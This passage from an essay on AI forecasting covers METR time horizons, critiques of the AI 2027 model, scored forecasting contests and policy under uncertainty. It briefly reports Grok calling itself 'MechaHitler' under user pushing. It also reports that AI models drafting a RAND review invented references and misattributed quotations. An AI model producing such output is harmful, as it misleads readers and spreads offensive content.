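Sarma and colleagues also note that Opus 4.5 was above the trend. Within a year, the measured horizon was almost four times what the line predicted. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 and corrected its analysis in March. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The one-hour starting point predates it, and lowering that figure too would widen the gap. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain because METR has few tasks of that length, but the trend would still be too low if the true figure were half as large.

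Kwa and colleagues had noticed that progress might have accelerated in 2024. A forecaster who relied on the trend in the newest models and assumed a doubling every four months would have predicted about 7 hours for February 2026, which is closer but still too low. Choosing between the two rates meant judging which years to include, and there was not enough data at the time to show which choice was right.

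This choice can matter more than the measurement. A month of work is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours. If each doubling takes 207 days, AI would reach that level in spring 2028. Growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.6 was faster, with a doubling every 97 days, and at that rate AI would get there in February 2027. Two models are a poor basis for a trend, especially since anyone looking for evidence of acceleration would pick this pair.

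Still, anyone could see within a year that the 207-day line was wrong and by how much, which was not possible with Biological Anchors. The line is also a good baseline for more elaborate models.

### The AI 2027 model

The AI Futures Project used METR's measure in the timeline model for *AI 2027*, a scenario it published in April 2025. The model forecast when a superhuman coder would arrive, meaning an AI system that could do all the programming that an AI company's best engineers do, but faster and more cheaply.

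The authors calculated the date in two ways. In the first, they extended the trend in METR's time horizon until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. In the second, they estimated when AI would reach a very high score on the research engineering tasks in RE-Bench, and then how long developers would need to close the remaining gaps between such a test and real work, such as handling large codebases and going without quick feedback. In both versions, they assumed that AI would speed up its own development. They ran each version many times with inputs drawn from their own probability distributions. The medians were 2027 and 2028.

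Eli Lifland, a co-author, gave 2030 as his own median. He thought the model might be missing something or have a poor framework, and he gave some weight to other approaches. This was sensible, but it means only part of his forecast came from the model and the rest came from judgement.

In June 2025 titotal, a blogger with a background in physics, published a long critique after going through the code. He objected mainly to the shape of the horizon curve. The forecast gave substantial weight to a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05. Infinitely many doublings then fit into 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so the time horizon becomes infinite at that point, whatever its starting length.

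As a result, the measured ability of current AI hardly affects the date. On this curve, a system that starts at 15 minutes needs 12 doublings to reach a horizon of 1,000 hours, which take about 32 months. A system that starts at about one second, a thousand times worse, needs 22 doublings, which take about 41 months. The ten extra doublings add only about eight months, whereas they would add 45 if the doubling time were constant.

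titotal also found that the curve fitted METR's past data badly, and that a graph the authors had shared did not show what their model produced. He had no objection to rough models as an exercise. He objected to readers treating this one as rigorous research when its authors had barely tested it against data.

Lifland accepted several of the criticisms and corrected the model. In July 2025 he moved his median for AGI from 2031 to 2033, giving the corrections as one reason. He still defended accelerating growth. A person who can manage a one-year project probably needs few new skills to manage a two-year project, so the later doublings may well be easier than the earlier ones. And if AI is ever to handle tasks of any length, its time horizon has to outgrow every exponential trend at some point. These arguments support some acceleration eventually, but not 10% per doubling or acceleration that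 starts now, and METR's data in 2025 were too sparse to settle either question.

The exchange is good evidence for one part of the modellers' case. A stranger found the faults within about ten weeks because the authors had published their code, and they then changed the model. But by then readers had seen the scenario, and few are likely to have followed the correction.

### Grading their own forecast

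In early 2026 the AI Futures Project checked the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) describes the procedure, which is to write a detailed scenario, wait, estimate how fast events are following it, and adjust the rest of the forecast to match. A pace of 1 means that progress was as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means it was half as fast.

| Prediction for 2025 | Outcome |
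|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified rises from 72% to 85% by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate reaches $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI reached this by October |
| Leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals | Zero to two months, by the group's estimate |

The group estimated that overall progress on the measurable predictions was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure it later revised. At 65%, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 would become 32, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 would become 51. The scenario has AI advancing from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, but at this slower pace the advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, and with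 that slowdown its newer model gave a range of mid-2028 to mid-2030.

The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. The group averaged within categories first and then across them. If every prediction counts equally, the mean pace is 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The group did not want these to dominate the average because its main uncertainty is how much ability a given amount of computing power produces. That is a fair reason, but it would be more convincing if the group had chosen the method before the results came in.

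On time horizons, the grade depends on which forecast is used. The group reported that progress was 1.04 times as fast as a central path from its April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the path on the graph it had shared, which contained the error. A reader who had relied on the graph would give the lower grade.

The group predicted how much AI would speed up the writing of better AI software. That prediction's grade fell mainly because the group later lowered its estimate of the speedup at the start of 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start. A forecast can't be graded cleanly when the forecaster also estimates the outcome.

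The predictions in prose are even harder to grade. The group judged most of them to be on pace, including the prediction that AI agents would be impressive but unreliable, but admitted that some were already true when it published them. The group had also predicted that 2025 would bring no incidents as extreme as the worst of 2023 and 2024, with a footnote excluding behaviour that users had prompted. Then xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", partly because users had pushed it to, and the group left open whether this counted. One reader complained that the scenario predicted "frequently" updated models without specifying how often.

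The group graded itself fairly harshly and published a spreadsheet of its numerical predictions and how it had resolved them. Outsiders can use the spreadsheet to calculate a different grade, as they can with Sergeant Finley's tornado counts. The problem remains because readers will mostly remember the 65%, and the same people made the predictions, decided what had happened and chose the average.

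### What a model that misses can teach

The clearest benefit of an explicit model is that forecasters can identify why it missed. When the AI Impacts median for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier between two surveys, nobody could point to the belief that had changed. With Biological Anchors, by contrast, Crox could compare growth in spending, prices and algorithms separately and find that algorithms accounted for most of the gap, so the next forecaster knows to measure algorithmic progress better.

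But the benefit covers only inputs that can be measured before AGI arrives. Astral Codex Ten concedes that it is still hard to tell whether Cotra's weighted average of anchors worked as she intended or was lucky, and an accurate forecast of computing power will not settle that question.

The forecasts also erred in different directions. Biological Anchors and the 207-day trend were too slow, while *AI 2027* was too fast for 2025. Then METR's study of Anthropic led Lifland to move his median for a superhuman AI researcher about three years earlier. No single correction, such as moving every date five years earlier, would have fixed all of these forecasts. Changing direction is not itself a fault, since a forecaster who could predict her next revision should already have made it. But several-year revisions so close together suggest that the ranges around these dates should be wide.

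A corrected model also has to be tested on new data. Crox's version of Davidson's model fits the growth of 2020 to 2025 because he used that growth to correct it, so only later data can show whether it predicts anything. Sarma and colleagues want outsiders to challenge the core assumptions of influential models and compare their predictions with outcomes as evidence comes in, as already happens with climate models. At present, bloggers and the modellers themselves do most of this work.

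The AI Futures Project has at least published some predictions that can be tested. If AI progresses at the scenario's speed, its 2025 model implies that by the end of 2026 AI will succeed 80% of the time at coding tasks that take a person about three working weeks. Its newer model implies that the tasks would be ones that take a person about a year. The two figures differ by a factor of about 17, so a good measurement would show which model better describes that speed of progress. However, METR considers measurements made with its current tasks unreliable above 16 hours.

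## The view that decisions should not wait for a mature field

Forecasters may need many years to learn how well their models and judgement predict AI. Meanwhile, governments have to write laws, and foundations have to decide what to fund. In 2021, Karnofsky argued that such decisions should not wait for AI forecasting to mature, although he agreed that no field was dedicated to it.

Karnofsky was defending the claim that transformative AI may make this the most important century in history. He imagined a reader who finds the claim wild, suspects self-delusion, does not trust herself to judge the arguments, and worries that the few people discussing them are too alike. She concludes, "Call me back when there's a mature field", meaning one with hundreds or thousands of experts who criticise one another and have reached a consensus like the one on climate change. Karnofsky had felt most of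 these doubts himself and rejected only her conclusion, for three reasons.

### There may be no time to wait

Karnofsky feared that transformative AI would resemble Covid-19 in slow motion, with the evidence there for anyone who looks but institutions failing to respond because the situation is so unfamiliar. He also asked readers to imagine that greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and that climate science did not exist. In that case, he argued, waiting decades for the science to develop before cutting emissions would be a very bad idea.

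Both comparisons assume something the reader doubts. Governments that delayed in early 2020 already had a mature science, epidemiology, to draw on and ignored it. Anyone who imagines a world without climate science still knows that emissions are harmful, but the reader has no such knowledge about AI.

But the argument works without the comparisons. Waiting is safe only if transformative AI is unlikely to arrive before the field matures, and that is itself a forecast. Someone who thinks nobody can forecast AI therefore can't assume it will arrive late. Anyone who started waiting in 2021 would still be waiting, and central estimates of the arrival date range from 2027 to the 2050s and beyond. Sarma and colleagues expect the disagreement may last until events settle it. The argument is a good reason to start preparing, but it doesn't determine what to do or how much to spend.

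### Drawing out the critics

Karnofsky's next reason was Cunningham's Law, the internet saying that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. He and his colleagues had first taken their ideas to AI researchers and economists, but the ideas were too vague for anyone to refute. They then wrote technical reports and had outside experts review them, including machine-learning researchers for Biological Anchors and economists for a report on explosive growth. The reviewers disagreed with some important points, but Karnofsky found no case where a report contradicted a clear expert consensus, and he came to believe the claim more strongly. That test was easy to pass, because a subject without a field has little consensus to contradict. He thought that if better critics existed, they would engage only once the claim was better known and more people took it seriously.

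His own organisation, Open Philanthropy (2023), later offered $225,000 for essays that could change its views on AI timelines and risk. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that interest rates would already be high if investors expected transformative AI within 30 years, because people who expect to be much richer soon, or dead, have less reason to save. A separate $75,000 went to the Forecasting Research Institute for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Open Philanthropy considered the best recent challenge to its views.

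The contest's winners were more sceptical about AI risk than the judges, but Schukraft wrote afterwards that he would not describe the entries as "collectively moving our views a ton". The objections may have been weak, or the judges may have been hard to persuade, and the contest could not show which.

Critics have had more effect when they could check something specific, as titotal did with the code of the *AI 2027* model. But Sarma and colleagues wrote in 2026 that there were still few independent models and that nobody had systematically tried to reproduce the influential ones. Karnofsky's prediction has been about half right, because publicity attracted many critics of the forecasts but very few people to build competing ones.

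The reasoning also has a gap, because publishing a claim and defending it in public is enough to attract critics, even before anyone bases a large decision on it. Acting on a claim may even make it harder to correct, because people are then hired or given grants for work that depends on the claim being true.

### Consensus as a requirement

Karnofsky's last reason concerned the general rule behind the reader's reply, that people should ignore any hypothesis that lacks a consensus. If everybody followed it, he could not see how a true hypothesis would ever become accepted. He had met a similar problem at GiveWell, which looks for charities with very strong evidence, such as randomised trials. People told him this standard would exclude some of the best opportunities, and he agreed. He accepted some risk of fooling himself "in exchange for doing the right thing when it counts most".

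The rule would exclude true claims, but it would also exclude false ones, and most startling new claims are probably false. Karnofsky limits the danger of acting on a false claim by asking people to look hard for flaws first. Even so, the argument suits some decision-makers better than others. A foundation that backs a mistaken idea mostly wastes its own money, while a government that does so may restrict people who never accepted the idea.

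### When a precaution pays

None of the three reasons says how likely an event must be before someone should act. Weather forecasters have a simple model for this, which *Predictability and economic value* traces to the early twentieth century. A person can pay a cost C for a precaution, or do nothing and suffer a loss L if the bad weather comes. If she believes that the weather has probability p, doing nothing costs her p × L on average. The precaution therefore pays when:

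p > C ÷ L

If a precaution costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent, as in an example from Palmer and Richardson's *Decisions, decisions…!*, a decision-maker should take it whenever the forecast probability of the loss is above 10%.

If a precaution against an AI accident costs 1 unit and would prevent a loss of 20 units (invented figures), it is worth taking whenever the probability of the accident is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

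| Forecaster's probability | Expected loss without the precaution | Cost of the precaution | Worth taking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4 | 1 | No |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| 60% | 12 | 1 | Yes |

Forecasters disagree about the precaution only if the 5% threshold lies between their estimates. Those at 2% and 10% disagree, while those at 10% and 60% agree despite being much further apart.

The decision depends on the precaution's cost as well as the forecasts. If the same precaution cost 8 units, it would be worth taking only at probabilities above 40%. The forecasters at 2% and 10% would then both reject it, and only the one at 60% would take it.

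The model breaks down when the loss is enormous. If the loss is a million units, a precaution that costs 1 unit is worth taking at any probability above one in a million, and nobody can use a track record to check an estimate that small. Sarma and colleagues similarly object that the common argument that preparing too little for AGI is worse than preparing too much can, taken to extremes, justify almost any spending on safety. They add that the harms of too much preparation are easy to overlook, because nobody can count the innovations that a bad rule prevented.

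### Planning for several futures

Sarma and colleagues would prefer governments to ask how to prepare for a range of AI futures rather than when AGI will arrive. They take defence planning as their model, since military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and its consequences would be severe. Similarly, a government can treat a forecast of AGI by 2030 as one scenario it should plan for, even if most of its advisers expect a later date.

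They then separate policies by how much each depends on when transformative AI arrives. Technical expertise in government and the ability to test AI systems are useful whether it arrives in 2030 or 2050. Strict safety requirements in the next few years make sense only if it arrives early, and a wait-and-see approach to jobs makes sense only if it arrives late. Some responses, such as help for displaced workers, can wait until AI has begun to displace them, but the necessary legislation and funding take years to arrange and have to come first.

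Sarma and colleagues want governments to decide in advance which observations would make them reconsider policies that depend on the date. In their two examples, governments would revise plans that assume a late date if AI systems completed several-week software projects without human help, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research.

It would be hard to tell when either trigger had been met. METR's current tasks can reliably measure only projects far shorter than several weeks. AI companies have the best data on how much AI research is automated, and people could disagree about what counts as "substantially". A government that wanted to use these triggers would have to write rules for deciding whether each had been met, as forecasting platforms do for their questions.

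Sarma and colleagues also warn against treating such indicators as trip wires that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests that were supposed to last for years, and none of these results changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to set in advance, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. Their caution is reasonable, but a trigger that commits a government only to think again is easy to ignore. As a middle course, a government could set the date and form of the review in advance and leave its outcome open.

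Sarma and colleagues disclose that GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 did the primary drafting of the RAND review, while people directed the work, checked the facts and revised the text. The drafts contained misattributed quotations, overconfident claims and references to papers that did not exist. Every co-author then checked every reference. That catches invented papers but might miss an outdated finding, such as Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken result about experts. Sarma and colleagues saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction. Still, the companies that make these models have a stake in AI policy, so using the models to draft the review fits poorly with its call for independent forecasting institutions.

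### Policies that do not need a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to act without waiting for experts to agree, but they would not base decisions on probabilities, which they think nobody can justify. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommend policies that stay helpful, or at least harmless, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. They call the general aim resilience, which means preparing now to limit damage from shocks nobody can predict.

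Many policies seem to pass this test. Narayanan and Kapoor list early-warning systems, whistleblower protection, compulsory reports of AI accidents, and more technical expertise in government, among others. People with very different forecasts have endorsed similar lists. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a runaway loop within two to ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Yet in an essay on common ground that Kapoor and Narayanan wrote with the *AI 2027* team, both sides supported independent audits of the most advanced AI systems, openness about safety measures, and government monitoring to detect any company secretly making very rapid progress.

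Agreement has not been enough to get these policies adopted. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even where the two camps agreed. They blamed a government with too many points at which someone can block a decision, an obstacle that better forecasts would not remove.

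Other policies help in one future and do harm in another. Limits on who may build or release powerful AI might help to contain a superintelligence, but if AI develops as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, they would concentrate power in a few companies and weaken everyone else's defences. Suppose that a ban on freely downloadable models averts 20 units of loss if superintelligence is near and does 5 units of harm if it is not (again invented figures). If p is the probability that superintelligence is near, the ban is worthwhile when 20p is greater than 5(1 − p), or when p is above 20%. Forecasters who put p at 10% and 60% agreed on the earlier precaution but would disagree about this ban. A half-strength ban would not resolve their disagreement, because it would halve both the benefit and the harm and leave the threshold at 20%.

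Narayanan and Kapoor recognise the conflict and recommend that governments, for now, cautiously promote open models while staying ready to change course. This seems to fail their own test, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. A government that changed course could stop only later releases. The recommendation makes sense if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, which is a forecast without a stated probability.

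### When the missing consensus matters

A government can also calculate the value of settling a disagreement. Suppose it gives equal weight to the forecasters at 2% and 10%. Their average is 6%, so the original precaution is barely worthwhile, since it costs 1 unit and averts an expected loss of 1.2. If the government could first learn which forecaster was right, it would skip the precaution at 2%, with an expected loss of 0.4, and pay 1 unit for it at 10%. On average it would lose 0.7 units instead of 1. Finding out is therefore worth up to 0.3 units, provided the answer comes before the accident. With forecasters at 10% and 60%, finding out is worth nothing, because the government should take the precaution either way.

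A lack of consensus is therefore a poor reason to put off audits, accident reports or government expertise. They are fairly cheap, useful in most futures, and a later government can undo them. It is a much better reason to hesitate over a measure that is expensive, hard to reverse or harmful if the forecast is wrong. But if the early forecasters are right, hesitating may do more harm than acting. A government considering such a measure has to decide which forecasters to believe, and the best evidence available is how their earlier forecasts turned out.

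## What scored forecasts of AI progress have shown

Researchers began scoring forecasts of AI progress in earnest only around 2021, so the record is short. Most of the scored forecasts are about how AI systems will do on tests, which is easy to check, and far fewer are about AI's effects on society.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who teaches machine learning at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Between 60 and 70 forecasters predicted the best score that any AI system would reach on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The first results were:

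| Benchmark | Subject | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams, from high school to professional level | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Images altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

If forecasters are well calibrated, about one result in ten falls outside their 90% range. In this contest, two of the four results did, those on the MATH and MMLU benchmarks. The best system had scored 6.9% on MATH when the contest opened, and the forecasters did not expect a score of 50% until 2025. Even that forecast had surprised Steinhardt, who thought progress would be slower.

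The MATH record came from Minerva, a Google model, and Google published it on the day the question closed. The best score until then was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Progress on a benchmark can come in a single jump, so a forecast for a given date needs a wide range, and the forecasters' ranges were too narrow.

Low pay may explain some of the error, since prizes averaged about $20 per person per question. Hypermind's software also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt separately paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a good record, about $2,500 to forecast MATH scores for 2026, with no such limit. The group gave only about a 25% chance that AI would score above 50.3% by then.

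Some forecasters did much better in the second year. *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) reported that the best MATH score had reached 69.6% by June 2023 and that OpenAI's GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU. These results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of the forecasts Steinhardt had published a year earlier, close to the middle of what he expected. Metaculus did slightly better, but the MMLU result was again far outside the Hypermind forecasters' range.

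Steinhardt had also written down his reasons. He correctly named most of the sources of improvement, but forgot that larger models would also train on more data. He was therefore right partly by luck, which no one could have learned from the score alone.

A forecast's accuracy also depended on whether the forecaster understood the rules. Steinhardt's rules excluded tools that run computer code, because a program can solve some competition problems by trying a thousand possible answers. Soon after the closing date, a version of GPT-4 that could run code reached 84.3% on MATH. A forecaster who misread the rule could have been wrong by 15 points even if they had judged AI progress correctly.

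### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

Some older forecasts can now be checked too. In 2016, AI Impacts asked 352 researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as folding laundry, writing a high school history essay and beating the best Angry Birds players. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared their median dates with what had happened by 2023.

By his count, six milestones came earlier than the median date and six came later or were overdue. Only Angry Birds fell outside the researchers' 90% range. They had predicted 2023 for the history essay, which was exactly right. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI should have met about half of the milestones by their median dates. In Alexander's table, nine milestones had median dates before 2023, and AI had met four of them by then.

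AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions again in the summer of 2022, and the new forecasts looked very inaccurate. By the time Alexander graded them, AI had met nine milestones, all before the median forecast date. For eight of them, the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of AI succeeding that early.

Part of this result follows from the timing. The earliest median date in the 2022 survey was 2024, so by 2023 a milestone could have arrived early but could not yet be late. But timing doesn't explain some of the errors. The researchers predicted that AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series in 2027, although the program Pluribus had already beaten champions in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey ended and met five milestones that the researchers had placed four to ten years away.

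They also predicted the order of the tasks poorly, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the expected and actual order. They expected AI to master Angry Birds first, but AI still had not mastered the game.

Alexander suspects that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. In the six years between the surveys, the typical milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had a fixed date in mind, and it would have moved six years if they always gave the same number of years, such as "six years from now". If he is right, the 2016 researchers' success was partly luck, because a reasonable-sounding wait happened to end at about the time ChatGPT appeared.

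Practised forecasters have a better record, but AI seems to be one of their weaker subjects. Vasco Grilo, a forecaster, collected 1,373 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. He compared the site's forecasts with those of a formula that uses only how often an event has happened before. Metaculus beat the formula by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 on those about AI. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site may have asked harder questions about it.

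### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, or XPT, from June to October 2022. The Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* lists 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters and 89 experts, though other accounts split them differently. Participants answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, some resolving within two years and others not until 2100. Over four stages, they made forecasts, explained them and tried to persuade one another. The Institute paid bonuses for convincing explanations and for accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

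The Forecasting Research Institute hoped that people with opposing views would change each other's minds. Few did, even among the most active participants, although they could earn money by persuading others. According to the Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert's final forecast was a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster's was 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

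Several participants later blamed the format for the lack of agreement. Teams of about a dozen mostly anonymous people had argued in written comment threads, and one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies. Among the experts, 51% dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The two groups also came from different circles, since 42% of the experts but only 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. The tournament therefore shows only that this kind of argument did not bring forecasters together, and other kinds might still do so.

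By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to four AI outcomes that occurred:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
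| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected slower AI progress than occurred, and the superforecasters underestimated it by more. Both groups expected climate technology to advance faster than it did. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, whereas superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

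The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate. Their greater accuracy on AI may therefore come partly from specialists' optimism about their own technology.

The groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions. The best and worst groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose scores would have placed them at about the 3rd percentile of participants.

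But individual participants did not beat two simple baselines, "no change" and "the trend continues". Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that changed slowly, and these baselines do well on such questions. The overall result is weak evidence about AI forecasting in particular, because "no change" would have missed all four AI outcomes. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat "no change" and no evidence that it beat the trend baseline.

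The Institute also compared participants' accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of risk by 2100, and every correlation was close to zero. One reason may be that the people most and least worried about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-range indicators, so the early results could do little to show which group forecast better.

More questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question will have a clear answer, but that answer will reflect only Bostrom's opinion about whether AGI exists.

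### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The forecasters in AI Digest's survey for 2025 were very different people. Most of the 421 entrants had come through the organisation's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

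| Benchmark | Best score after OpenAI's o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, so some entrants based their forecasts on lower starting scores than others did. Epoch AI judged the benchmark forecasts to be mostly right, and two were almost exact. It called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best known score was 66.3%, but a later correction to 72.6% doubled the error to nearly 13 points. All five forecasts were still good compared with a forecast of no change.

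Entrants' written reasons help explain the misses. On Cybench, some went by a general sense that the test was difficult and did not extrapolate from past scores. Others expected AI companies to withhold high scores that might alarm regulators. On SWE-bench Verified, some argued that scores tend to rise quickly to the ceiling once they start climbing. This was a sensible inference from past benchmarks, but it led to forecasts that were too high.

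The entrants also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. OpenAI raised all three ratings, giving the medians a Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% each time. A fourth question, about persuasion, could not be scored because OpenAI dropped the category. Three results are too few to judge anyone's forecasting skill, and all three depended on decisions by OpenAI.

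Their forecasts of wider effects were too low for revenue and too high for public concern about technology. The entrants expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion; the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Even from the correct figure, the threefold yearly growth that the bolder entrants assumed would have produced only $19.2 billion. The entrants also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

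These forecasters' accuracy on benchmarks doesn't favor 2030 over later dates for high-level machine intelligence, because people who expected it later scored just as well. The AI Futures Project pointed out that the forecasters' median date was 2030 and that they were about right on benchmarks, which would naively suggest that AI was on track for that date. Three named members of the Project came 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413, which is a good result, although only those who agreed to be named are listed.

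### Early results for 2026

Many of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's questions are about 2030 or 2040, so few of its forecasts have been scored yet. On LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, median forecasts for 2030 were low, while the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60%. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. In 2026, a forecast for 2030 can be proved too low but not too high, so early results will make cautious forecasters look worse than they may in the end. The panel's forecasts of METR's time horizon for the end of 2026 will be a fairer test.

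Ajeya Cotra has scored a set of her own forecasts. In January 2026 she named an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. She gave AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each harder one. In Planned Obsolescence (2026), her newsletter, she reported where they stood on 13 August:

| Area | Easier task (80%) | Status | Harder task (20%) | Status |
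|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a practised top player at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Far off |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a ten-minute film fit for a festival | Possible by December |
| Making games | Make a simple two-hour visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent ten-hour text adventure | Not done |
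| Mathematics | Solve the year's hardest Olympiad problem | Done | Write a paper good enough for a top journal | Ambiguous |

Cotra thought AI was reaching such milestones 30–50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on track. A simple count suggests a smaller difference. She had given five tasks an 80% chance of success by the end of December and another five a 20% chance, which implies five successes by then, or about three by mid-August if successes arrived evenly. The actual number by mid-August was three or four. This count doesn't refute her estimate, because it ignores how early each success came, but ten tasks are too few to establish a difference that small.

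The ambiguous case shows how hard it is to score such forecasts. AI systems had proved or disproved more than a dozen open mathematical conjectures, but several people told Cotra that AI still could not write the paper well enough. She decided that AI had met her forecast in spirit. She also relied heavily on two AI models to score her forecasts, and they disagreed about how to score the birthday party.

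In the summer of 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem that year. These are famous unsolved math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The blog counts this forecast as a failure, but the question is best treated as unresolved until mathematicians confirm an AI proof. The wording of the question will also matter, since LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), from the Institute's panel, used a looser event in which AI solves such a problem or substantially helps to solve it. If a proof does hold up, that one miss would not show that the forecasters were poorly calibrated, because events given a 5% chance should happen about one time in twenty.

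### Forecasts that came too early

Outside the tournaments, many predictions have instead overestimated the pace of progress. *2025 in AI predictions* grades a dozen public predictions about 2025, and nine of them expected too much too soon. Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Problem in 2025. The critic Gary Marcus correctly predicted that no system would manage more than four tasks from a list he had drawn up with Miles Brundage.

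This is a convenience sample, and people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make striking public predictions about next year. Some of the grades also depend on interpretation. Amodei's forecast fails if "the code" means the work of programming, but might do better if it means lines of text. Still, forecasters seem to overestimate AI if we judge by the most outspoken of them, and to underestimate it if we judge only by the XPT.

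Self-driving cars are the best-known case of a technology arriving later than forecast. On 1 January 2018, when companies were promising cars that needed no human help, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about such cars, AI and space travel, and promised to grade them every year until 2050. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that his predictions had held up well but that he had been "a little too optimistic", although readers in 2018 had found him pessimistic.

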